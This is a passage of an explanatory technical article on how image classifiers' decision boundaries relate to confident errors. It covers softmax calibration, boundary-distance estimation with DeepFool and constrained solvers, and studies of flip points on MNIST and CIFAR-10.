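# Decision boundaries and confident errors in image classifiers: what boundaries reveal and whether formal guarantees can repair the errors

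## How an image classifier decides, and what its confidence means

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship", "cat" or the digit "8". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on images that people have labelled. The network also returns a number between 0 and 1, which users commonly read as its confidence in the label.

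A classifier gives every possible image a label, so it divides the space of all images into regions, one for each class. An error is an image that lies in the wrong region. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the examples of a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera, which must either act on each prediction or pass the case to a person. Such a system passes low-confidence errors to a person but acts on an error made at 98% confidence, even when people can easily read the image.

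Researchers studying these confident errors have two main questions. The first is what they can learn about an error from the borders of the regions and the image's position relative to them. The second is whether an engineer can change the network to provably remove chosen errors without worsening its classification of other images.

### From pixels to a label

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard network built from stacked layers of image filters. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Each layer combines values from the layer before and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, called the image's features. The space of all such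 lists of 512 numbers is the feature space.

The final layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten classes by taking a weighted sum of the features. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this step as z = Wφ + b, where φ is the list of features, W a table of weights with one row per class, b a list of constants and z the list of logits. Gogulapati's network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 92.92%.

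The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class k) = e^(logit k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

The results are positive and add up to 1. The largest of them, the softmax score, is the "confidence" of the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits matter. The most important difference is the logit margin: the highest logit minus the second highest. With two classes it settles the confidence completely, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(highest logit) gives

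confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit margin))

With two classes and a margin of 4, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−4)), which is about 1/1.018, or 98%. With ten classes, the other eight also receive some of the probability, so the two-class figure is an upper bound. For a given margin, the confidence is lowest when all nine losing classes tie for second place.

| Logit margin | Confidence, two classes | Lowest possible confidence, ten classes |
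|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

In the two-class column, raising the margin from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this flattening as saturation, in which the probabilities quickly approach their limits away from the border of a region and no longer reflect differences between easy and hard images.

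### The decision boundary and the distance to it

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define it equivalently as the set where the logit margin is zero. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call an input on the boundary a flip point.

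The boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, because logits are weighted sums of features, but it is generally curved in image space, because the layers that compute the features are nonlinear. In a second study, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) show this curvature directly. They drew straight lines between flip points of a two-class network and plotted the softmax scores along them. If the boundary had been flat, both scores would have stayed at 50% along the lines, but they did not.

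An image's boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that brings it to a decision boundary. Length usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values, but some studies use the largest change to any single value. Distances measured in different ways, or for inputs on different scales, are not comparable.

Finding the exact distance takes a numerical search, but a rough estimate needs only two quantities at the image itself. One is the gap between the winning logit and a rival's logit. The other is the gradient of that gap, the list of its slopes with respect to each input value. The length of the gradient is the rate at which the gap closes in the steepest direction. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero after

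boundary distance ≈ logit margin / length of its gradient

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this first-order formula by replacing the curved boundary with a flat surface that touches it. Strictly, one repeats the calculation for every rival class and keeps the smallest result, because the class with the third-highest logit may have a nearer boundary than the runner-up if the gap between its logit and the top one shrinks faster as the image changes.

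In a two-class classifier, confidence depends only on the logit margin, but the distance to the decision boundary also depends on how steeply the margin falls. Two images that each have a margin of 4 both get a confidence of 98%. If the margin's gradient has length 25 at the first image and 2 at the second, the boundary is 4/25 = 0.16 away from the first and 4/2 = 2.0 away from the second, more than twelve times as far.

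A classifier's confidence can change while an input's distance to the boundary stays the same. If we multiply all the weights and constants of the last layer by two, every logit doubles, so a margin of 4 becomes 8 and a confidence of 98% becomes 99.97%. The gradients double as well, but inputs that tied before still tie, so no boundary moves and no prediction or boundary distance changes.

The steep case occurs in practice. In their work on flip points, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show a handwritten "8" from the MNIST collection of digits that their network read as a "3" with a softmax score of 98%. The boundary with the "8" region was 0.16 away. Since "8" can have had at most the remaining 2%, its logit trailed by about 3.9 or more, and that gap closed over a distance of 0.16: an average slope of at least 24. (Their distances are between lists of 100 numbers computed from the pixels, so they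 do not translate into changes of brightness.)

The first-order formula explains why confidence doesn't reliably indicate an image's distance from the boundary, but it estimates that distance poorly. It assumes that the slope at the image stays the same all the way to the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the remaining terms in the derivation, which vanish only if the logits change linearly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the formula's estimates with flip points they had computed for a network that sorts ships from planes. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was about half the true distance. For images farther away, it was too small by a factor of up to 20 or more.

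Some writers nevertheless treat the size of the logits as a stand-in for distance. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* takes boundary distance to be proportional to the largest logit, which is too strong as a general rule. Xu and colleagues warn that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance. In feature space, the distance to the boundary between two classes is exactly the difference of their logits divided by the length of the difference between their rows of weights. The logit margin is therefore proportional to distance in feature space if all pairs of rows are equally far apart, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

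Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the relation carries over to images. They used 32 networks that had all gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network resist small changes. For each network, they ranked test images by logit margin and by estimated boundary distance, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree fully and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in all but two networks. About 64% of all pairs of images have the same order in both rankings at 0.28, and over 92% do at 0.85. The logit margin is therefore often a usable guide to which of two images is nearer the boundary in these networks. The result may not extend to ordinary networks, where almost every image may lie close to a boundary.

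### Near-boundary errors and deep errors

Confident errors therefore come in two kinds. In a near-boundary error, like the "8" above, the image lies just inside the wrong region, at a point where the logits change steeply. In a deep error, the image lies so far inside the wrong region that no small change to it would correct the label. No natural cut-off separates the two, so researchers who sort errors this way have to choose a distance from the boundary as the threshold.

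Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that more than 73% of their networks' mistakes on MNIST had a softmax score of 80% or higher, and that almost all the mistakes were close to a flip point, which is a point on the decision boundary. They suggest that mistakes far from any flip point would expose faulty inputs or groups with too few training examples, but they did not test this.

Evidence for deep errors is more indirect. Shin and Kim describe a case that their error detector cannot catch, in which an image's features are typical of the wrong class. This describes the image's position in feature space, and confirming that the image itself lies deep in the wrong class's region would require measuring its distance to the boundary. Kalita and Singh found that networks classifying retinal scans made many wrong predictions that survived six mild changes to the image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast,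 blur and JPEG compression. We would expect deep errors to be this stable, but stability does not prove that an error is deep, because the six changes may not move the image toward its nearest boundary.

Closeness to a boundary does not prove that a prediction is wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an image near the boundary can be on either side of it.

### Calibration and ranking

A reader might take a confidence of 98% to mean that 98 of every 100 such predictions are right. A classifier is well calibrated if this kind of match holds at every level of confidence. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions in it that are correct, and averages the gaps.

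Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, ran this test on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was right on 86.2% of images, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with a gap of 3.8 points. Earlier studies had mostly found networks too confident, but ConvNeXt and the other recent designs were not confident enough. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one well-chosen number, cut the gap to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer. Like the doubling experiment, it changes the confidences without moving any boundary or correcting any error.

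A well-calibrated classifier can still make confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions at 98% confidence, about 200 will be wrong, and the confidence score can't be used to tell which ones.

Confidence scores help pick out errors if wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones. A classifier that is right 93% of the time and assigns 93% confidence to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate errors from correct predictions. The standard measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct predictions have scores of 99%, 95% and 80%, and two errors have scores of 97% and 60%. The correct prediction scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a correct prediction and an error, so the AUROC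 is 4/6, or about 0.67. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling always keeps the order when there are two classes, but with more classes it can swap the order of some pairs of images because the softmax score also depends on the lower logits.

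In Gogulapati's experiment, the softmax score ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.923. Shin and Kim tested five main ImageNet networks on harder images, including corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. The average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for three of the five, which were chosen to span the range from weaker to stronger softmax rankings. These rankings are useful, but a high AUROC can hide a group of confident errors because it averages over all pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. Gogulapati also set a threshold on entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, and accepted only the more concentrated predictions. This rule accepted 84.82% of the test images. The network misclassified 2.05% of those, about 174 images, which was roughly a quarter of all its errors. The experiment covers one network from one training run, so the exact share may differ for others.

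Kalita and Singh tested whether stability reveals errors that the softmax score misses. They compared images with about the same logit margin and asked whether the logits of misclassified images moved further under the six mild changes. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Their test concerns everyday distortions, however. Boundary distance measures the response to the most damaging small change, and that response can be much stronger.

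### What "clear to people" means

A classifier's errors are more puzzling on images that are clear to people than on blurred or ambiguous ones. One way to test whether an image is clear is to show it to twenty people, along with the classifier's list of classes, and check that at least nineteen choose the same label. Another is to show it for a tenth of a second and check that nearly everyone can still name the class. The second test is stricter, because people may also come to agree on a badly written digit after studying it. The first test can also expose errors in the data set, because the recorded label is wrong if most annotators choose the classifier's label instead.

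Either test is fair only if people and the network are given the same input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network received 200 numbers computed from each photograph, and an image rebuilt from those numbers loses some resemblance to the original. A ship that is easy to recognise in the photograph may be much harder to recognise in the rebuilt image.

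## How to find the nearest point on a decision boundary

Measuring an image's boundary distance means finding its closest flip point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary state this search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, i the class that the network predicts for it, and j a rival class. The task is to find an input x′ that solves:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖

subject to z_i(x′) = z_j(x′),

z_i(x′) ≥ z_k(x′) for every other class k,

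and every pixel of x′ having a valid value.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, and z_i(x′) is the logit of class i at the new input. The first condition makes the two classes tie. The second requires the tie to be for the highest score, because a tie for a lower place does not affect the label. The third rules out inputs that are not images, such as those with negative brightness. With ten classes, the predicted class has nine rivals, so there are nine problems to solve. The boundary distance is the smallest of the nine resulting distances. For the handwritten "8" that the network labelled "3", these distances ran from 0.16 (to the boundary with "8") to 2.16 (to the boundary with "4").

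The problem is hard because it is not convex. In a convex problem, every point on the straight line between two permitted points is also permitted, and the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl. A search that keeps making small improvements can then stop only at the best solution. Distance is bowl-shaped, but the set of flip points bends, so a line between two of them usually leaves the set. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew a straight line between every pair of test ships that their ship-versus-plane network classified correctly. If the boundary were flat, all the lines would have stayed inside the "ship" region, but 11% of them left it.

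On such a surface, a search can stop at a local minimum, a flip point that is closer to the image than nearby points on the boundary but not the closest overall. Its distance from the image is still an upper bound on the true distance, because the point is on the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that no boundary lies within some radius of the image, which is a task for formal verification.

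### The exact answer in feature space

The problem becomes easy if distance is measured between lists of features instead of between images. The last layer computes z = Wφ + b, so the gap between two logits is

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · φ + (b_i − b_j)

where w_i and w_j are the two classes' rows of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The features at which this gap is zero form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space with many dimensions.

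A change v in the features alters the gap by (w_i − w_j) · v. For a given length of v, the gap shrinks most if v points exactly opposite to w_i − w_j, and it then shrinks by ‖w_i − w_j‖ × ‖v‖. The shortest change that closes the gap completely therefore has length

distance = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

If j is the runner-up, the numerator is the logit margin. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula for any linear classifier and takes the smallest value over all rival classes, which may not be the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up's logit trails the winner's by 4, and their rows of weights differ by a vector of length 5. The runner-up's hyperplane is then 4/5 = 0.8 away. If a third class trails by 6 but its weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 10, its hyperplane is only 6/10 = 0.6 away.

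A feature distance of 0.6 can correspond to a faint change in one image and a drastic change in another, because the earlier layers stretch some pixel changes and shrink others. If we know that a pixel change of length d never moves the features by more than L × d, the pixel distance must be at least 0.6/L. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note that such a limit follows from the sizes of the weights in each layer, but multiplying the limits of many layers can make L so large that the bound is useless.

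There is no matching upper bound, because the nearest point on the hyperplane may not correspond to any image. In a ResNet-18, for example, each feature is an average of non-negative numbers. If the nearest point on the hyperplane has a negative feature, no image produces it.

### From one gradient step to DeepFool

In image space, the gradient of the logit gap replaces w_i − w_j, and the formula becomes the first-order estimate from the previous section.

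That estimate can be wrong when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose the gap is (3 − t)² − 1 after a move of length t in the steepest direction. At the start, the gap is 8 and falls at a rate of 6, so the estimated distance is 8/6, or about 1.33. But the gap reaches zero at t = 2. The estimate is too small because the slope flattens along the way.

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, corrects for this by repeating the estimate:

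1. Compute the gap to each rival class at the current image, along with the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient and pick the rival with the smallest result.
3. Move the image by that distance in the direction in which the gap to that rival falls fastest.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 with the new image.

In the example, the total distance moved after each round is 1.33, 1.87, 1.99 and 2.00. The procedure tends to land on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the whole change by 2% at the end to flip the label.

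The DeepFool paper reports that the method usually needs fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the Euclidean length of the image's list of pixel values. An older optimisation method needed changes of 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. A cruder one-step attack needed changes of 12%. DeepFool also scales to larger inputs. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, it took 0.8 seconds per image on a graphics processor and found changes averaging 0.19% of the image's length.

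DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest change. Each round follows the slope at the current image, which can lead to a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. But it ends at an image with a different label, so the distance to that image is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The one-step estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because it is calculated at the original image without checking that a boundary lies at the estimated distance.

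DeepFool needs little enough computation to be run repeatedly. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, call the exact distance intractable and use DeepFool's result in its place. They measured 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images throughout the training of a network on pictures of clothing. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again. The average measured distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while accuracy was still improving. Because DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, this decline would overstate the change in the true distances if DeepFool came closer to the shortest route late in training than early on.

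### Constrained optimisation and homotopy

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solve the full problem directly with general-purpose optimisation software. The solver starts at the image and adjusts x′ until all the conditions hold and no small adjustment shortens the distance. After it reaches a flip point, it keeps searching for closer ones nearby, whereas DeepFool stops at the first one it reaches.

The solver relies on gradients, which can become extremely small or large as they pass through many layers. When this makes the direct search fail, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use a homotopy method, which starts with an easier problem and gradually turns it into the original one. They first smooth the nonlinear functions in the network's hidden layers, which keeps the gradients in a manageable range, and adjust the constants of the last layer so that classes i and j tie at the image itself. This makes the image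 its own closest flip point in the altered network. They then restore the original network in up to ten small steps. After each step, they solve for the closest flip point again, starting from the previous solution, which should be close to the new one.

A search took less than a second per image on a 2017 laptop, for networks with 100 to 2,304 inputs. To check the results, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several solvers on the ship-and-plane network. The solvers almost always found the same point, and for fewer than 5% of images one type of solver found a closer flip point than the others did. This agreement makes large errors less likely but does not rule them out, because solvers that start from the same image may all stop at the same local minimum.

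The approach also works directly on pixels. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used one of the same solvers on two ResNets that take all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image as input. They too say that finding the exact nearest point is infeasible for deep networks, and they treat their distances as upper bounds.

### How far off the shortcuts are

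Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used the ship-and-plane network to check methods that need less computation against the flip points their solvers found. The network has twelve hidden layers and classifies 84% of test images correctly.

The one-step gradient estimate fell far short of the true distances, mostly because of the assumed slope. Searching along the gradient direction for the actual crossing gave a distance that was on average only 1.06 times that of the closest flip point. This search adds little computation because it involves a single variable.

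The gradient often pointed in the wrong direction, and the angle between it and the direction of the closest flip point tended to grow with distance. But a moderate error in direction adds little to the length of the path. If the boundary is flat, a path that is off by an angle θ is longer than the shortest path by a factor of 1/cos θ, so an error of 19 degrees adds only 6%. The method also failed for 7% of the images because the path left the set of valid images before it reached any boundary. A search along one direction can't recover from this, but a constrained solver can change direction.

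They also tested a common type of attack that limits changes to a set length, here 0.5, and searches within that limit for the image that the network assigns most strongly to the wrong class. For one photograph of a ship, this produced a "plane" at a distance of 0.494, although a flip point lay at 0.178. The attack overshot because it seeks a high score for the wrong class, and that score rises deeper into the wrong region. The straight line from the ship to the attack's image crossed the boundary well before its end, so a search along that line would have removed much of the excess distance.

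A fixed budget can also be too small. For another image, the closest flip point the solver found was 2.14 away, so an attack limited to 0.5 could not succeed unless the solver had missed a much closer one. A failed attack would show only that it found no flip point within 0.5.

These figures come from one small network with smooth nonlinear functions, and the "true" distances are the shortest that the solvers found. The exact factors may differ for other networks, but locating a crossing should still work better than extrapolating to one, because its advantage does not depend on how the logits curve.

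### Searching with labels alone

All the methods so far need the network's gradients, but someone who can only submit images and read the labels can still find flip points by bisection. They start with the image and any second image that has a different label. The line between the two images must cross a boundary, because the logits change continuously along it. They submit the midpoint, keep the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Twenty submissions narrow the crossing to about a millionth of the original line.

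The flip point found this way may be far from the closest one, since the second image was arbitrary. A search can get closer by taking small steps along the boundary, each combining a random sideways move with a slight move toward the original image. If the new point still has the other label, the search keeps it. Otherwise, it discards the point and tries another step. The search can require thousands of labels and, like the gradient methods, may end at a local minimum. But the current point always gives an upper bound on the boundary distance.

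### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

A simpler test would be to add random noise to an image many times and see whether the label changes. It usually misses a nearby boundary because images have so many dimensions.

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary changes that distance. Noise of length r spread evenly over n dimensions has a typical size of r/√n in any one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55, so noise typically has to be about 55 times as long as d to reach the boundary. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the factor is about 443.

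Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared gradient-based attacks with random changes on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes and used gradients to find a small change that flipped each image's label, where one existed. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, with lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the successful attack. Even the longest random changes mostly failed to flip the label, although they made the object hard to recognise. If the boundary were flat, a random change ten times as long as the distance to it would flip the label less than once in ten million attempts. The occasional successes therefore suggest that the boundaries were curved or that some attacks had not found the nearest point on the boundary.

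Sutton and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simple model. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions nearly all points of a ball lie close to distance ε from this boundary. If the points are spread evenly, the probability that a random change of length up to δ leads to a misclassification is at most

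(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 2.5, the noise can be fifty times as long as the typical boundary distance. The bound is only about two in a billion for a 256 × 256 colour image, which has 196,608 values. It rises to about 0.73 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A bound that high gives little information, so the experiment is better evidence at that size.

One might conclude that the boundary comes close to an image only in a few isolated spikes. Paiton and colleagues found otherwise. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they located the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distances grew slowly. They also drew random directions that mixed these 50, and the boundary was usually not much farther away in those. (They counted only crossings at valid images, which for the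 ordinarily trained network covered as few as 40% of the directions drawn.)

Noise can easily fail to cross a boundary that is close in 50 perpendicular directions. On average, only 50/3,072 of the noise's squared length lies in those directions, which corresponds to about 13% of its length. The rest lies in directions where Paiton and colleagues did not establish that the boundary is close.

This weakness affects tools that depend on random changes, such as LIME, which explains individual predictions. LIME randomly perturbs an input until it has points on both sides of a boundary, then fits a flat surface between them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, criticise both the random perturbation and the assumption that the boundary is flat.

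### Generating points along a whole boundary

The closest flip point describes the boundary near one image. Studying the whole boundary between two classes requires many points spread along it, preferably ones that look like real images. Bisecting between random pairs of training images often fails to produce such points. The line between a car image and a bird image may pass through the region of a third class, and where it does reach the car-bird boundary, the point there tends to look like one picture laid over the other.

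Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, address both problems with a method called DeepDIG. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. They train the first autoencoder to rebuild images of one class, say cars, so that they look similar to the originals but the classifier labels them "bird". A second autoencoder slightly changes these altered images so that the label returns to "car". The two outputs resemble each other and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then bisects between them until it reaches an image for which the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

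The table shows how often the bisection succeeded between the digits "1" and "2" in MNIST and between cars and birds in CIFAR-10. The comparison methods bisect between random pairs of training images or between an image and its nearest neighbour of the other class in feature space.

| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
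| Fully connected network, MNIST | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

Karimi and colleagues judged by eye whether the generated images looked realistic. The digits did, but the cars and birds had lost their colours. The generated points also come only from parts of the boundary that the autoencoders can reach by making small changes to training images. The points are useful for studying the boundary's shape. For example, Karimi and colleagues drew lines between pairs of them and counted how often the predicted class changed along the way, to measure how folded the boundary is.

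*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures the volume of a thin layer around the whole boundary. If the layer is thin enough, its volume is proportional to the size of the boundary, which the study uses to measure how complex the classifier is.

A tie between the two highest logits is the only reliable sign of a decision boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves that, in one idealised two-class problem, the boundary can also be found by looking for inputs where the network reacts most strongly to small changes. But it also presents cases where this method fails because sensitivity is lowest on the boundary or the same there as everywhere else.

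### Exact boundaries in piecewise-linear networks

Parts of the boundary can be computed exactly for the many networks that use the ReLU as their nonlinear function. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network acts as a single linear function. The inputs that share one pattern of states form a linear region, and any piece of the decision boundary inside that region is flat.

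An example with one input shows how this gives an exact answer. Suppose the logit gap after a move of length t is 3 − t − 2 × max(0, t − 1). Below t = 1, the ReLU term is zero and the gap is 3 − t, which reaches zero only at t = 3, outside the region. Above t = 1, the gap is 5 − 3t, which reaches zero inside the region, so the distance to the boundary is exactly 5/3, or about 1.67. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimate of 3, so the one-step estimate can be too large as well as too small.

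With many inputs, the nearest point on each flat piece is still easy to compute. The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with 100 ReLUs has 2^100 possible on/off patterns, about 10^30. Many never occur, but an image classifier still has far too many that do to list them all.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this explosion by restricting the input to a plane, such as the one through three training images. The linear regions then become polygons, which the program computes exactly, and the decision boundary becomes line segments crossing them. Every point on these segments is provably a flip point. SyReNN, another tool for piecewise-linear networks, also computes exact partitions along lines and planes. An exact partition of the line between two images gives every boundary crossing, whereas checking a series of points along it can miss two crossings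 that lie close together.

According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), SplineCam can handle industrial-scale networks because most of its calculations run in parallel on graphics processors. The number of dimensions in the slice is a stricter limit, and the paper leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices to future research. A plane through a CIFAR-10 image contains only two of the 3,072 independent directions in which the image can change. The distance to the closest flip point on that plane is exact for the plane, but it is again only an upper bound for the full image space. The methods are also not exact for networks with smooth nonlinear functions, such as the ship-and-plane network.

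## What the distance and direction to the boundary say about errors

The handwritten "8" that a network labelled "3" with 98% confidence lies 0.16 from the boundary with "8". The boundaries with "5" and "2" come next, at 0.56 and 0.58, followed by "9" at 0.90, and the other five are more than 1.2 away. A user who doesn't know the right answer can tell from these distances that a small change would switch the label to "8". Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest reporting such a result as a low-confidence "3" that may be an "8".

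This advice helps only if wrong predictions usually lie closer to a boundary than correct ones, and if the class on the other side of the nearest boundary is usually the right one.

### Mistakes on handwritten digits

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked both conditions on MNIST. They split the 60,000 training images in half and trained one twelve-layer network on each half. The networks received 100 numbers per image from a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its contrasts at different positions and scales. Each network classified its own half perfectly and got about 97.6% of the other half right, so together they made about 1,450 mistakes.

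Almost all the mistakes were close to a boundary, and more than 73% had a softmax score of at least 80%, which amounts to over a thousand confident errors. Correct predictions tended to be farther from a boundary. For every misclassified image close to at least one boundary, the boundary with the correct class was the nearest of the nine, or tied for nearest.

However, many correct predictions also lie near a boundary. For one of the networks, 9,463 training images were within 0.75 of a flip point. That network made only about 714 mistakes on the whole training set, so it classified at least 92% of these images correctly. If people reviewed every image within 0.75 of a boundary, they would mostly be checking correct predictions. A smaller threshold would flag fewer correct predictions but might miss more mistakes.

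Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also conclude that the softmax score cannot identify mistakes, because it ranged from 31% to 100% for mistakes and from 37% to 100% for correct predictions. But the score could still rank most mistakes below most correct predictions even though the ranges overlap. If most correct predictions score above 99% and most mistakes score between 80% and 99%, a few exceptions can make the ranges overlap while the AUROC stays high. They compare softmax and distance in plots and give no AUROC for either, so it is unknown how much better distance is.

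They found a similar pattern in a medical data set, where each record contains 30 measurements from an image of breast cells. Their network classified 94.7% of the test records correctly. Every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4%, and the average score was above 99% for both correct and incorrect predictions. The average boundary distance was 0.022 for the mistakes and 0.103 for the correct predictions. This is the clearest case in their study where distance separates mistakes from correct predictions and softmax does not, but it rests on only about six mistakes.

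Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to measure distances to the boundary in networks that take pixels as input, on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Misclassified images were on average significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, with both ordinary and adversarial training. They also moved closer to the boundary as training went on. This is expected for mistakes in the training set, because training moves the boundary toward them to correct them. The two groups may still overlap heavily, however, and Mickisch and colleagues did not test how well distance identifies individual errors.

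### What the directions show

The path from an image to its closest flip point also shows which changes would flip the label. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary looked for patterns in these paths using a network that sorts ships from planes. The network used 2,304 wavelet coefficients per photograph and classified 84.2% of the test images correctly. For one ship that the network labelled as a plane, the closest flip point looked almost the same as the original photograph.

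A single path may reflect the quirks of one photograph, so they analysed the paths of all the misclassified ships together:

1. For each misclassified ship, subtract the image from its flip point. The result is a list d of the changes that would bring it to the boundary.
2. Stack these lists into a table with one row per image.
3. Find the list u of length 1 for which the sum of (d · u)² over all rows is largest, usually after subtracting the average row. This u is the first principal component, the pattern that accounts for as much of the variation between the paths as any single pattern can.
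4. Keep the pixels whose entries in u are above a threshold, here 0.05, and look at what those pixels show in each photograph.

For many of the misclassified ships, the selected pixels contained the prow. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary see this as a possible weakness of the network that deserves further study.

The finding suggests where to look for a cause but does not establish one. The method selects the same pixel positions in every photograph, and a ship's prow may often fall there because of how people frame photographs of ships. The study does not include a comparison with randomly chosen positions, which would show whether the overlap is unusual. It also does not include the more direct test of changing only the prow and checking whether the label changes.

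Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also report that the paths occupy few dimensions. The rank of the table, which counts its independent directions, was 162 for planes and 170 for ships, out of a possible 2,304. But a table's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, and the network made only a few hundred mistakes in total, so the ranks could not have been much higher whatever the paths looked like.

Flip points can also serve as extra training data. For a misclassified "8", the closest flip point lies between the image and the region the model classifies as "8". Adding that point to the training set with the label "8" tends to push the boundary toward the misclassified image and perhaps past it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary added one such point for every mistake in the MNIST training set. Test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%, or about 40 fewer errors on 10,000 images.

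This gain is not guaranteed, because training reduces an average loss over all images and may leave a particular error in place or create new ones elsewhere. The added points also lie on the old network's boundary, which may differ from the retrained network's. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did not compare the gain with that from simpler additions, such as second copies of the misclassified images.

### Distances in feature space

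In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) measured boundary distances in feature space for a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's last hidden layer has only 64 features. He required the flip points to have non-negative features, as real images do in this network, and this constraint keeps the problem convex.

For the first test image, a cat, the nearest boundary was the one with "bird", at a distance of 2.546. The network therefore labels any image "cat" if its features lie within 2.546 of this cat's features. The features of 437 training images and 69 other test images are within that distance. The network is guaranteed to label all of these images "cat", but the label would be wrong for any that show something else, such as a dog.

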